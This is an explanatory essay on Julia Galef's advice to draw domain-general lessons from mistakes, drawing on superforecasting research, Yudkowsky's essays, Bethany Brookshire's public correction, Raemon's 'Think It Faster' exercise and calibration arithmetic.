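# Learning domain-general lessons from mistakes, a practice in Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset

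## What the practice is and where it comes from

Learning domain-general lessons from mistakes is a habit that the American writer Julia Galef recommends in *The Scout Mindset* (2021), her book on motivated reasoning. People who discover that they were wrong usually do no more than correct the mistaken belief. Galef suggests that they also ask what they can learn from the error about how they reason, because the answer may help them with unrelated subjects.

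Galef came to this practice as a teacher. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit whose workshops taught people to apply ideas from cognitive science, economics and philosophy to problems in their own lives. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), she recalled having assumed that people who knew about biases and fallacies would reason better. She came to think that they mostly lacked the motivation to apply this knowledge to themselves. In what she calls soldier mindset, a person defends what he already believes, or would like to believe, against the evidence. In scout mindset, a person tries to find out what is there, as a scout does when drawing a map. Everyone does some of both. According to EA Forum's *Julia Galef*, soldiers treat being wrong as a humiliating defeat, while scouts treat it as a chance to revise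 their picture of the world.

### Three habits of superforecasters

"How to Be Wrong", chapter 10 of The Scout Mindset, is about superforecasters, the most accurate participants in psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Galef credits them with three habits. They change their minds a little at a time, recognise when they were wrong and re-examine the process that led to the error, and learn domain-general lessons.

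Tetlock's research gives some reason to look to this group for advice on handling error. According to a 2015 Econlib review of his book *Superforecasting*, he found that "perpetual beta", the degree to which someone is committed to updating beliefs and improving, predicted who became a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence, the next strongest predictor. But this is a correlation, and the measure combines belief updating with self-improvement, so the finding doesn't show whether reviewing mistakes made anyone more accurate.

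The case for small changes is partly arithmetic. On the podcast Two Pages with MBS (2021) Galef read aloud from *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, a collection of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationality blog LessWrong. She chose a passage in which, she thought, readers of her own book would recognise its starting point. Yudkowsky's rule there is that the probability you hold now must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is:

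P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Suppose you are 80% sure that a new job will work out. A dull first month has a 30% chance of happening if the job is going to work out and a 45% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a dull month is then 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 33%. If the month is dull, your confidence should fall to 0.24/0.33, about 73%. If it isn't, your confidence should rise to 0.56/0.67, about 84%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 80%, so nobody who reasons like this can expect their confidence only to rise. A drop from 80% to 73% is ordinary, and you would still believe the job will probably work out. Galef told her host that each such adjustment is "emotionally gentle". People who see things in black and white have to resist every contrary fact, because accepting even one would mean giving up the whole belief.

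Recognising an error is harder, because there is nearly always an excuse available. Galef singles out the excuse "I Was Almost Right", according to Rob Bensinger's *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* (2021). Bensinger quotes her as saying that superforecasters instead ask, "What does this teach me about how to make better forecasts?" Tetlock had documented the excuse years before his tournaments, in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (1998). He found that experts on world politics embraced stories of what nearly happened when those stories rescued a failed forecast. The tendency was strongest in experts with a high need for closure and simplicity. The same people resisted such stories when a near miss would have undermined their view of history.

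Near misses can be informative, because sometimes a forecaster really was almost right. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock illustrated this kind of thinking with the film *Sliding Doors*, in which a woman's fate depends on whether she catches a train. He said that superforecasters apply their sense of chance in areas where even very sophisticated people do not. But people tend to say "almost" only about their misses, which suggests they are using it as an excuse. A forecaster who wants credit for near misses should also take less credit for forecasts that only narrowly came true.

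According to Bensinger's outline, Galef argues that an error in a field you don't care about can still teach you something "about how the world works, or how your own brain works", and about the biases that tend to sway you. It can also help you absorb a lesson you had accepted only in the abstract. The part about how the world works is less precise than the rest. In this report, a domain-general lesson is a conclusion about how one reasons that applies to subjects other than the one the mistake was about. A domain-specific correction fixes the mistaken belief or others about the same subject.

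Suppose a man tells his sister that a restaurant is open on Mondays, and they drive there and find it shut. He could learn that it closes on Mondays, or that restaurants in the area often change their hours, but both lessons are domain-specific. If he thinks about why he was confident, he may notice that he was relying on one visit several years ago and never asked himself how old the memory was. That lesson is domain-general because it applies equally to a colleague's job title, the price of a train ticket or the law on rental deposits.

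For somebody who eats out in that town every week, the correction about opening hours may well be more useful. But forecasters in a tournament answer questions on many subjects. The Econlib review quotes two typical ones: whether an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China would kill more than ten people in the next month, and whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. A forecaster who misses the first and learns something about Chinese poultry markets may never use it again. If she learns that she changes her estimate too much in response to a single alarming headline, she can apply that to the euro question the same afternoon, and to every later question that involves an alarming headline. The more varied the questions, the fewer chances she has to reuse a domain-specific correction.

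A bad general lesson can also cause errors in many areas. If the headline was good evidence and she was just unlucky, she will now underreact to headlines on every subject. The argument for general lessons also assumes transfer, the use of something learned in one setting in a different one, which people don't do automatically.

Galef has a second argument for taking unimportant errors seriously. In the Clearer Thinking interview, she granted that most people get no direct benefit from getting a political question right. But she said that admitting an error about politics strengthens a general habit of second-guessing one's first answer, which then helps with a business idea or a relationship. On this argument, someone could benefit just by practising the admission, without working out why he had been wrong. In the restaurant case, the benefit comes from information, so the admission is worth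 little until he has found the stale memory.

Galef puts the informational version most plainly in The Last Word on Nothing's *Learning to Think Like a Scout*. She praises the science journalist Bethany Brookshire for publicly correcting a claim about her own emails and then asking what had led her to it. Galef thinks that knowing what kinds of mistakes your brain makes, and in which situations, makes you a better thinker in general.

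### Yudkowsky and the painful admission

Galef said openly on Two Pages with MBS that Yudkowsky's *How to Actually Change Your Mind* was one of the first things that got her thinking about the motivational side of reasoning. Freddie deBoer, in *Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset*, suspected that she was trying to keep her book at a distance from Yudkowsky and the rationalist movement, the community that grew up around LessWrong, though he said he might be reading too much into it.

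*The Importance of Saying "Oops"* (2007), an essay by Yudkowsky in the same collection, is far from "emotionally gentle" in tone. It opens with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Yudkowsky had been reading a history of the collapse and was struck that the executives never admitted to a large mistake. He imagines them treating each new catastrophe as a good idea that hadn't worked out, with the only remaining problem being how to hide it on the balance sheet. After the bankruptcy, the former chief executive, Jeff Skilling, told Congress that Enron had been a great company. Yudkowsky concludes that people who admit only small local errors will make only small local changes.

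He himself had grown up on the ideal of a thinker who eventually gives way to contrary evidence, but he came to believe that this ideal put too little emphasis on speed. Looking back on a large mistake of his own, he saw a long series of concessions, each as small as possible. He writes that he could have moved much faster if he had "simply screamed *Oops!*" So he recommends acknowledging a fundamental problem in a single watershed moment instead of dividing it into small mistakes, which he thinks is worth the pain. He also warns against enjoying the drama or becoming proud of admitting errors, since it is better to get things right the first time.

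Enron is weak evidence because it is one company, Yudkowsky knew how the story ended, and executives who hide losses may fully understand their mistake. His account of his own concessions is better evidence because he can report what he was doing at each step, though it still relies on one man's memory.

Yudkowsky's essay is close to Galef's practice in its complaint about people who never confess "a global mistake where a local one will do" and who learn as little as possible from each error. Their "tiny local patches" are much like domain-specific corrections used to avoid a harder question. But he conflates the size of a mistake with the generality of its lesson. An investor may lose his savings on one company and learn only about that company, while the man at the locked restaurant lost an evening and learned something he can use for years. Galef's version is more useful here because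 people don't have to wait for a disaster before they look at how they think.

Yudkowsky's later habit is closer to Galef's. He has said that whenever something surprises him, he looks back and asks what change to his model and way of thinking would have helped him predict it better, without predicting a lot of other things worse. The habit applies to any surprise, large or small, and doesn't require a humiliating turning point. The last condition guards against overfitting, which means drawing a lesson that explains one past mistake but makes other judgments worse.

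### Updating or admitting a mistake

Galef wants people to stop treating "I was wrong" as if it meant "I screwed up". The Motte's *Book Review*, a reader's review on an online discussion forum, quotes the central passage on this from chapter 10. Galef writes that someone who has learned new information and reached a new conclusion was not necessarily wrong to think differently before. "The only reason to be contrite is if you were negligent in some way." By negligence she means following a process you should have known was bad, or being wilfully blind, stubborn or careless. Otherwise she recommends the word "update", which she describes as routine and low-key, the opposite of an overwrought confession of sin.

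In *The Scout Mindset*, a set of reading notes, Matuschak points to the reason for this choice of words, which is that Galef traces motivated reasoning more to emotional causes than to cognitive ones. If people defend false beliefs because giving them up hurts, it makes sense to make giving them up less painful. Galef made the same point to Clearer Thinking using present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate consequences. Admitting an error feels bad now, and the benefit, a smaller chance of repeating it, comes later.

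Yudkowsky wants people to admit a large error all at once, even if it hurts, while Galef wants small adjustments that hardly hurt. They differ partly because they are discussing different amounts of evidence. Galef's small adjustments respond to a stream of weak evidence, and Yudkowsky recommends the same thing in the passage she read aloud. In "Oops" he criticizes someone who already has enough evidence for a large change but makes it a little at a time. The averaging rule forbids that too. If you are 90% sure of something today and expect to be 50% sure by the summer, you should be 50% sure now. A run of small downward steps doesn't by itself show that someone has broken this rule, because bad news sometimes does arrive in a row. But if you could predict the next step when you took the last one, you were conceding ground gradually instead of updating on the evidence you had.

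Galef and Yudkowsky also mean different things by admitting error. "I was wrong" can mean that the belief was false, that the reasoning behind it was faulty, or that the speaker ought to have known better. Galef mainly wants to separate false beliefs from blame. A forecaster who correctly gives a coin a 95% chance of heads and then sees tails has nothing to apologise for or fix. Yudkowsky is writing about fundamental faults that a person has been refusing to look at. By Galef's definition, this would often count as wilful blindness or stubbornness, and she too allows contrition in those cases. Her own example of real fault, on Two Pages with MBS, is sharing a sensationalist article without checking it when she knew better. Even then, she responds mildly, saying that she screwed up and will do better next time.

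In the remaining errors, the reasoning was faulty but nobody was negligent. I suspect this is the largest group, and it includes the man at the restaurant. Hardly anyone checks how old a memory is before answering a casual question, so by Galef's standard he doesn't need to be contrite, which seems right. But he can also truthfully say that he has updated on new information, that the restaurant closes on Mondays, and stop there without changing the habit that misled him. In this case, the gentler framing does make an error easier to pass over.

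Galef would presumably answer with the habit she admires in superforecasters, re-examining the process behind a judgment. This only works if people apply it to errors that feel blameless, since they have an interest in concluding that they weren't negligent. "I did the best I could with what I knew" may well be true, but people have to look at how they reached the judgment to find out, and they have no reason to look if they assume it's true from the start.

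The painful framing has a similar weakness. Saying "I've been a fool" doesn't identify which step in the reasoning went wrong, and a person can say it with great feeling and learn nothing. It also makes it more painful to ask whether one was wrong, which matters most for the people least willing to ask. Yudkowsky replies that admitting a large mistake all at once hurts less than conceding it in many small steps. Galef finds the small adjustments freeing. Both are generalising from their own experience, and the Motte reviewer's main criticism of *The Scout Mindset* is that Galef makes her case almost exclusively through anecdotes.

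Galef's framing seems the better default for everyday errors, because they are so common that few people will go through a humiliation over each one. It works less well for the slow retreat that Yudkowsky describes. Each of his grudging concessions could have passed as a routine update, and thinking of them as updates would not have prompted him to add them up. Someone who has revised the same belief downwards three or four times could ask whether the revisions have a common cause and whether the next one is already foreseeable.

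## How to find the general lesson in a single mistake

Bethany Brookshire, the science journalist whose correction Galef praised, has a PhD and mentions it in her email signature. One Monday morning she found replies from two scientists she had asked for interviews, a man who addressed her as "Ms. Brookshire" and a woman who addressed her as "Dr. Brookshire". This felt familiar, so she tweeted that men reply to her with "Dear Bethany" or "Hi Ms. Brookshire" and women with "Hi Dr. Brookshire". She added that it wasn't 100% but was "a VERY clear division". The tweet got more than 2,000 likes, and other women replied that the same thing happened to them.

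Brookshire grew uneasy. Her claim was about emails that were sitting in her mailbox, and she hadn't looked at them. So she went through two years of correspondence and counted. Thingfinder's *An intersectional Schrödinger's cat of disrespect* (2018) gives her figures for 268 scientists:

| How they addressed her | Share of all replies | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 78% | about half | about half |
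| No greeting | 11% | 68% | 32% |
| "Dr. Brookshire" | 7% | 63% | 37% |
| "Ms. Brookshire" | 2.6% | 43% | 57% |

Only about 26 people had used either title. About 12 men and 7 women wrote "Dr.", and 3 men and 4 women wrote "Ms." These numbers are too small to show that men are more respectful, but they clearly don't match the pattern Brookshire had described. She published them with an apology. She attributed her error to recency bias, giving too much weight to the latest examples, and confirmation bias, favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Galef told The Last Word on Nothing that everyone should ask the question this diagnosis answers: "what process was I using that led to me getting this wrong?"

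The question is easier to answer as part of a longer procedure:

1. Write down the old belief and how confident you were.
2. Recover what you knew and thought at the time, from written records where possible.
3. Find the step in your reasoning that failed.
4. Phrase the lesson at several levels of generality.
5. Test each version on other judgments you have made, including correct ones.
6. Turn the version that survives into a rule with a trigger: "when X, do Y".

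The search for the failed step comes from Galef. The levels of generality and much of the advice on triggers come from *The "Think It Faster" Exercise*, a post by Raemon, a designer of the LessWrong website. The test comes from Yudkowsky's habit of reviewing his surprises. Forecasters routinely write down their beliefs with probabilities. The order of the steps and the emphasis on written records are a synthesis, and the emphasis is based on research into hindsight.

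### Recovering the old belief

It helps to have the belief in the exact words you used, because a loose paraphrase makes it easier to say "I was almost right". About two thirds of the people who skipped the greeting in their emails to Brookshire were men, so if she had remembered her claim as "men are less polite in emails", she could have counted the result as a partial success. She could also have fallen back on the larger claim that scientists are biased against women, which, as Galef pointed out, her emails didn't disprove. But her tweet was public, and its claim was about how men and women addressed her.

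The confidence matters because it determines how much there is to explain. Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, the blogger Scott Alexander's public error log, includes a post in which he gave 60-40 odds that the drug fluvoxamine treated COVID. Later studies found that it didn't, but Alexander says that, at those odds, it wasn't exactly a mistake. If he had said 95%, he would have had more to explain. Judging whether 60% was the right figure would take a whole record of predictions. Brookshire gave no number, and she would have been unwise to invent one afterwards. Her capital letters are the best evidence that she was very sure.

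People are bad at remembering what they used to think. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) define the bias as believing that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than it was before. Their example is a voter who in August 2008 gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning, then decides after the election that it must have been at least 80% all along. They distinguish three forms: misremembering one's own forecast, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it.

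A person can sincerely feel that a result was hard to foresee and still misremember their own forecast. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, a 2021 study, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew the outcome, which is the reverse of the usual bias. Yet they remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, by about 7 points on average. If the original forecast was wrong, this shift in memory makes the error look smaller than it was.

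Written records prevent hindsight bias. Without them, it is still worth trying to set the outcome aside. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) asked people to judge probabilities in hindsight and then again as if they didn't know the result, and the second estimates were lower.

But people can't reconstruct evidence they have forgotten. In 2017 Alexander wrote that Ritalin, unlike Adderall, didn't raise the risk of Parkinson's disease. When readers told him of studies suggesting that it probably does, he corrected the claim, but he couldn't retrace how he had come to believe it. He thinks he heard it from some people he expected to know. The studies were enough for a domain-specific correction, but he could only have guessed at a lesson about his reasoning.

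Brookshire was in a better position because she had the tweet, the two emails that prompted it and the mailbox she could have searched. She lacked only a record of which earlier emails had come to mind that morning.

### Finding the step that failed

Brookshire read two replies, recalled others like them, concluded that there was a pattern and announced it. Noticing the two replies was not a mistake. Recency bias and confirmation bias explain why she remembered so many similar cases, but not why she published the claim without checking her emails. Publishing without checking is the more useful step to work on, because she has little control over which emails come to mind but can decide to count them.

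Someone who stops at naming a bias can say "that was confirmation bias" after every error and carry on as before. In *Knowing is Half the Battle* (2014), Santos and Gendler proposed retiring the idea in their title, which comes from the closing slogan of the G.I. Joe cartoons. Kristal and Santos called this idea the G.I. Joe fallacy in a 2021 working paper quoted in *The Cognitive Bias Paradox*, because knowing about a bias does not always allow a person to overcome it.

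Another danger is settling on the first cause that comes to mind. Roese and Vohs call this myopia and count it among the consequences of hindsight bias. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, an observer might have blamed the pilot and looked no further. Investigators eventually traced the crash to a small piece of metal on the runway. Teachers who debrief trainees after a simulation run the same risk, according to *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* (2024). Often they have seen the scenario many times and know how it ends, so they may oversimplify how events led to the outcome and suggest unfounded causes.

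The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which doctors learned the correct diagnosis in a case, and some also had to give a reason why each rival diagnosis might have been true. Those doctors showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who try to think of ten find it hard, conclude from the difficulty that the alternatives were far-fetched, and become more convinced that the actual outcome was inevitable.

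If the count had confirmed Brookshire's tweet, no one would have suggested a review. But she would have reasoned the same way and skipped the same check, so publishing would still have been a gamble. If a supposed fault disappears when you imagine a better result, you were probably judging the result and not the reasoning. For the same reason, Tetlock and Dan Gardner tell forecasters to examine their successes too, in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, the appendix to *Superforecasting*. They warn that a forecaster may have been right only because two errors cancelled out, and will get a nasty surprise if he keeps reasoning that way.

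Self-blame also cuts the search short. In *Praiseworthy Wrongness* (2018), a Graph Paper Diaries post on the Brookshire case, a blogger who audits work in medical care wants a "no blame" culture because frightened people hide errors. The post ranks the possibilities for staff from best to worst: not making the mistake, catching it yourself, having a colleague catch it, and having an outsider catch it. The blogger concedes that without blame, staff may come to think that confessing is all they have to do, but Brookshire also went on to ask why she had made her mistake.

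### When there was nothing to do better

Many people get this far and conclude that they couldn't have done any better. That conclusion is comfortable, which is a reason to doubt it. Roese and Vohs note that saying "I never could have seen it coming" clears people of blame. People tend to say it about setbacks in which they felt in control, such as trouble at work or in a relationship. After an election or a match that they only watched, they are more likely to say they knew it would happen.

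Sometimes, though, it is true. Roese and Vohs open with a malpractice case in which a doctor missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who had a later X-ray that clearly showed the tumour, testified that the first doctor should have seen it. Roese and Vohs think it is proper to use the later image to treat the patient, but unreasonable to expect the first doctor to have known what only that image could show. A careful review of the case might well find nothing to change.

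Raemon has often heard people say that they couldn't have done better, which he thinks is "almost always false". He has found that arguing the point is less useful than asking what skill would have helped if they had already trained it, and whether they are likely to need that skill often. His claim is reasonable for puzzles and design problems, where a better answer could have been found, but too strong for forecasts, because things that a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely fail to happen one time in five.

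A review can show that nothing could have been done better, but that possibility is no reason to skip it. Anyone who reaches that conclusion should be able to say what information they had, what else they could have looked at and why they didn't. Brookshire couldn't have defended herself this way, because she could have found the answer in her own mailbox.

### How general to make the lesson

Raemon's main example comes from his own work. He spent three days designing a page on which LessWrong authors could approve definitions of jargon, and it stayed cluttered however he rearranged it. His colleague Oliver Habryka looked at it, said that the information hierarchy was "all over the place", and in 20 minutes made something much better. Raemon wrote down four possible lessons:

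- In interface design, avoid overwhelming the user, and simplify or combine elements until the hierarchy is clear.
- In interface design, identify all the constraints and follow a plan that can satisfy every one of them.
- In other kinds of design, such as planning a ritual or an event centre, avoid overwhelming people and simplify.
- In any difficult problem, identify all the constraints and follow a plan that can satisfy every one of them.

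He varied both the depth of the advice and the range of situations it covers here. He thinks the narrowest and broadest lessons are both worth keeping. The narrowest is useful because he'll design many more interfaces and doesn't want to rediscover the same tricks each time. The broadest, the advice about constraints, could help with any problem that takes several hours.

Brookshire could also draw several lessons from her mistake. The narrowest is "Before I post about how people greet me, count the emails." A much broader one is "Before I announce a pattern, check the data I already have," and "Never trust impressions" applies to nearly everything.

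All three rules would have prevented the tweet, so she can't use it to choose between them. For that she needs Yudkowsky's condition for avoiding overfitting, that a change mustn't end up "predicting a bunch of other things worse". She would take some of her other judgments, good and bad, and check how each rule would have changed them.

The rule about greetings would be harmless, but it would hardly ever apply again. "Never trust impressions" would do a lot of harm, because journalists rely on impressions to judge whether a source is being evasive or a press release sounds too good. Brookshire's unease about her tweet was also an impression, and if she had followed this rule, she would have ignored it and never counted.

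The middle rule works well. If a pattern is real, the check confirms it and delays her post only a little, and the rule doesn't apply when she has no data. The check needn't have taken long, because she could have looked at just 20 replies. She could have expected about 16 to use her first name, roughly half of them from women, which would have been enough to refute the claim that women call her "Dr." The sample would have included only about two titles, too few to show who prefers "Ms."

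A test of a general lesson has to include correct judgments, and most people keep no list of those. In Alexander's log, at least three errors seem to come from taking someone's word: the claim about Ritalin, one about who had funded a charter city, and one about a doctor's part in a scandal. Following the rule "Find a second source before repeating a claim" might have prevented all three. But he logs only his mistakes, so the log can't show how many correct claims he took on trust, or how much he would have left unwritten if he had checked each one.

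Writers on the subject disagree about which way people usually err. Tetlock and Gardner say that people more often learn too little from failure, but warn that they can also learn too much. As Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* summarises their example, a forecaster who was basically on the right track but made a small technical mistake with large effects shouldn't throw out his whole approach. A reader of the appendix on LessWrong complained that most of its advice amounts to finding the right balance between two extremes, without enough context to tell where the balance is. Yudkowsky's condition at least gives a way to look for that balance.

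Raemon has mostly seen people generalise too little. He suggests erring towards the broad lesson and narrowing it when it starts to cause problems. This is sensible when an overly broad lesson wastes a few minutes of thought, as when he reconsiders every constraint on a design problem he already knows how to solve. It is riskier for beliefs. Someone who becomes a little too sceptical of everything they hear may be wrong for months before it causes any problems, so they should run the test first.

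### A rule with a trigger

People can write down a lesson and still fail to apply it, as Raemon did. He once spent days on an elaborate set of examples for a language model, then found that the simplest prompt, with a single example, did better. He noted the lesson that he should try the simple thing first. The next day, he and his colleagues started on something complicated, and he was annoyed with himself when the simple version turned out to work.

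A trigger is meant to bring the lesson back at the right moment. Psychologists call a plan of the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y" an implementation intention, and they have tested such plans mostly on everyday behaviour. The effects are modest. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (2026), three earlier meta-analyses of planning and healthy eating found average effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26 standard deviations. The 0.26 fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (2026) reported an average of 0.31, which fell to 0.18 without small studies that had unusually large effects but rose to 0.52 without studies at high risk of bias. Checking one's reasoning is very different from eating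 healthily, so these results justify little more than trying a trigger.

An if-then plan may not become a habit by itself. Some psychologists have suggested that such plans create "instant habits", but *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* (2022) points out that this goes against the standard view that habits form through repetition.

The trigger has to be something a person can notice before the mistake. "When I'm showing confirmation bias" doesn't work, because confirmation bias feels like being right. Brookshire could use "When I'm about to post that one kind of person does something more than another, I'll look at my last 20 cases first," because she can notice when she is typing such a claim.

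Raemon recommends listing occasions in the coming week when the lesson might apply, making a plan for remembering it, and predicting whether the plan will work. If you wouldn't be surprised if the plan failed, it needs improving. It is also worth setting a date to check whether the plan worked. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), people predicted how well they would do on a memory task and were then told how they had done. Five rounds of this made their later predictions more accurate, but in a second experiment, with 416 participants, predictions without feedback were ineffective.

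### The "Think It Faster" exercise

Raemon's written exercise covers much of this procedure. He based it on Yudkowsky's questions about how he could have reached a conclusion sooner. When Raemon asked for details, Yudkowsky seemed to have been doing this for so long that he couldn't easily break it into steps. Raemon isn't sure Yudkowsky would endorse the exercise.

First, you list the steps you actually took and, next to them, the fewest steps a magically intelligent being could have taken. Then you cut wasted effort from the first list and add steps to the second until it no longer seems like magic. As you do this, you note clues you almost followed up and skills or principles that would have helped. In the second half of the exercise, you consider where else the lesson would have helped, where it might help next week, and how you'll remember it.

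Brookshire's first list might be to read two replies, recall similar ones, tweet, watch the tweet spread, feel uneasy, count the replies and apologise. The magical list has one step, knowing that there is no pattern. A realistic version is to read the replies, wonder whether there is a pattern and look at some old emails. Her unease was the clue she almost followed up, but it came after she had posted, and the exercise would have her look for an earlier moment when she could have felt it.

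The magical list risks hindsight bias because you write it knowing the answer. To guard against this, Raemon requires that the final list not commit you to constantly spending a lot of thought on minor clues. The exercise also aims for speed, while Galef is concerned with accuracy. The two goals coincide in Brookshire's case, but a forecaster doesn't benefit from learning to reach the wrong answer sooner.

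The full exercise can take an hour, which is too long for regular practice. Raemon suggests doing it thoroughly a couple of times, then asking which few thoughts mattered most and what prompts would have led to them. Those prompts make up a five-minute version for whenever something takes too long or comes as a surprise. He expects most people to find one to three occasions a week to use it. After a mistake like Brookshire's, four questions would cover most of what matters: what exactly did I claim, what had I looked at, what else could I easily have looked at, and when am I next likely to do the same thing?

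Readers of Raemon's *"Think it Faster" worksheet*, a shorter version of the post, have adapted it further. One made a template and later reported some success in learning to think faster, though none that came directly from the template. Another keeps a file of lessons and reviews some weekly and others monthly. He found that rereading them wasn't enough, and now wants to think of a specific occasion in the coming week or month when each one might matter.

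## How to check lessons against a record of predictions, and whether reviews work

Brookshire could tell from one mistake that something had gone wrong, because she could see which check she had skipped. Wrong predictions are usually harder to interpret. A calibrated forecaster's stated confidence matches her results, so she should be wrong about one in five of the things she calls 80% likely. When one of those predictions fails, she can't tell from that miss alone whether she reasoned badly or was unlucky.

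### What a run of misses shows

Suppose she makes 20 unrelated claims at 80% confidence. If she is well calibrated, she should expect 4 misses, but by chance she will get 6 or more about 20% of the time, and 8 or more about 3% of the time. Six misses are therefore no reason to change anything, but eight are a good reason to suspect overconfidence. Having fewer than 8 doesn't rule out overconfidence, because if her 80% claims came true only 60% of the time, she would still have fewer than 8 misses in about 42% of such runs.

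These figures assume that the claims are independent. Five predictions that depend on the same election can all fail together, and they should count as closer to one miss than five. Searching the record for patterns also produces false alarms. If she is perfectly calibrated and sorts 200 claims into ten subjects of 20 each, there is a 28% chance that at least one subject will have 8 or more misses. She might conclude that she is overconfident about sport when the extra misses were due to chance. She can test the idea on her next 20 claims about sport.

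It also helps to compare two specific explanations of a forecaster's record. Suppose the forecaster's 90% claims come true either 90% of the time, which would make them calibrated, or only 70% of the time, which would make them overconfident. A single miss favours overconfidence by 3 to 1, because an overconfident forecaster misses 30% of the time and a calibrated one 10%. Each success favours calibration by 9 to 7. Three misses in ten therefore favour overconfidence by (0.3/0.1)³ × (0.7/0.9)⁷, or about 4.6 to 1. If you began by thinking there was a 20% chance that the forecaster was overconfident, this record raises it to about 54%.

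| Misses in ten claims at 90% | Odds in favour of overconfidence | Chance of overconfidence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 to 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 4.6 to 1 | 54% |
| 4 | 18 to 1 | 82% |

One miss in ten is evidence that the forecaster is calibrated, but someone who reviewed only the misses would not see that rate. With three misses, he would multiply 3 × 3 × 3 to get a ratio of 27 to 1 and conclude that he was 87% sure of a fault, although the full record makes that fault about as likely as not.

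### From the score to the cause

A calibration record can show that someone is overconfident, but not why. The Brier score, which forecasting tournaments use to measure accuracy, can help show how much knowing the reason would improve that person's accuracy. For each possible outcome, you square the difference between the probability you gave it and what happened, counting 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. You add up the squares for each question, then average those sums across all questions. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible.

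The forecaster whose 90% claims come true 70% of the time scores 0.50, the same as if she had answered 50% to everything. If she notices the gap and says 70% instead, her score improves to 0.42, but she still doesn't know what went wrong. Suppose she then conducts a postmortem, a review of how she reached her judgments, and finds that half the claims were about when she would finish her own work. Only 50% of those came true, compared with 90% of the rest. By saying 50% about her own deadlines and 90% about everything else, she would score 0.34. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that a forecaster who is right about 80% of her 80% claims scores 0.32. That was roughly the middle of the field in Tetlock's tournament, where the best forecaster in the second year scored 0.14.

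For the first step, Galef offers a quiz in chapter 6 of *The Scout Mindset*, according to the Motte's *Book Review*. Readers state how sure they are of each answer, then plot the share they got right at each level of confidence. Points below the line of perfect calibration indicate overconfidence. For beliefs that don't come with a number, she suggests imagining a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if self-driving cars are on the market within a year, and the other pays $100 if you draw the one grey ball from a bag of otherwise orange ones. If you would choose the ball bet with four balls in the bag but the car bet with eight, your confidence in the cars is between 12.5% and 25%.

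For the second step, Tetlock and Gardner's *Ten Commandments* tells forecasters to look for the errors behind their mistakes and to ask, "Where exactly did I go wrong?" They add that avoiding the most recent mistake isn't enough, because forecasters have to limit both misses and false alarms, and reducing one can easily increase the other. They also give an extreme example of hindsight bias, which probably affects anyone who thinks they could have predicted in 1940 that Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown army officer, would win the 1952 presidential election.

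One forecaster published such a review in 2020, after spending much of six months on forecasting, and picked out lessons that might apply elsewhere. The most interesting was that most of the forecaster's mistakes had emotional rather than technical causes. Another was that it is often hard to find a good outside view, meaning an estimate based on how often similar things have happened. Neither lesson could have come from a calibration chart. But the review didn't include a count of each kind of error or a check on whether later forecasts improved. One reader replied that forecasting seemed to have improved their own reasoning too, and wished for empirical work on the question.

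### Training in forecasting tournaments

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module of under an hour and others to no training. Both groups then forecast events such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years, by 10 to 11% in the first, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The comparison included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions, so it could be misleading if training affected who kept forecasting. Mellers et al. found that training improved calibration and resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

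This is unusually good evidence that people can learn to reason better across many subjects. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare exception because there is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions.

It is much weaker evidence for postmortems. The trainers taught them as one of ten principles, along with others such as using comparison classes and adjusting forecasts when appropriate, and never tested them separately. They wanted to win the tournament, so they tried everything they thought might work. They added postmortems only in the third year, after the training had already produced its two largest gains. The smaller gains afterward don't mean postmortems did any harm, because the questions, the volunteers and the rest of the training also changed.

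In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes for the principles they had used when explaining a forecast. Forecasts that cited comparison classes were more accurate than average, while the 88 whose explanations cited postmortems scored much worse. The researchers suggest that this is because people normally conduct postmortems after bad forecasts. If so, the result reflects when people review their reasoning rather than whether the review helps them.

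Volunteers in the same trial could see their scores and rankings, and many returned for another year. Untrained volunteers who returned were no more accurate than untrained newcomers in the second year, and slightly less accurate in the third. A year of scored predictions evidently didn't teach them much by itself. This isn't a test of reviews, though, because nobody had instructed them to study their errors.

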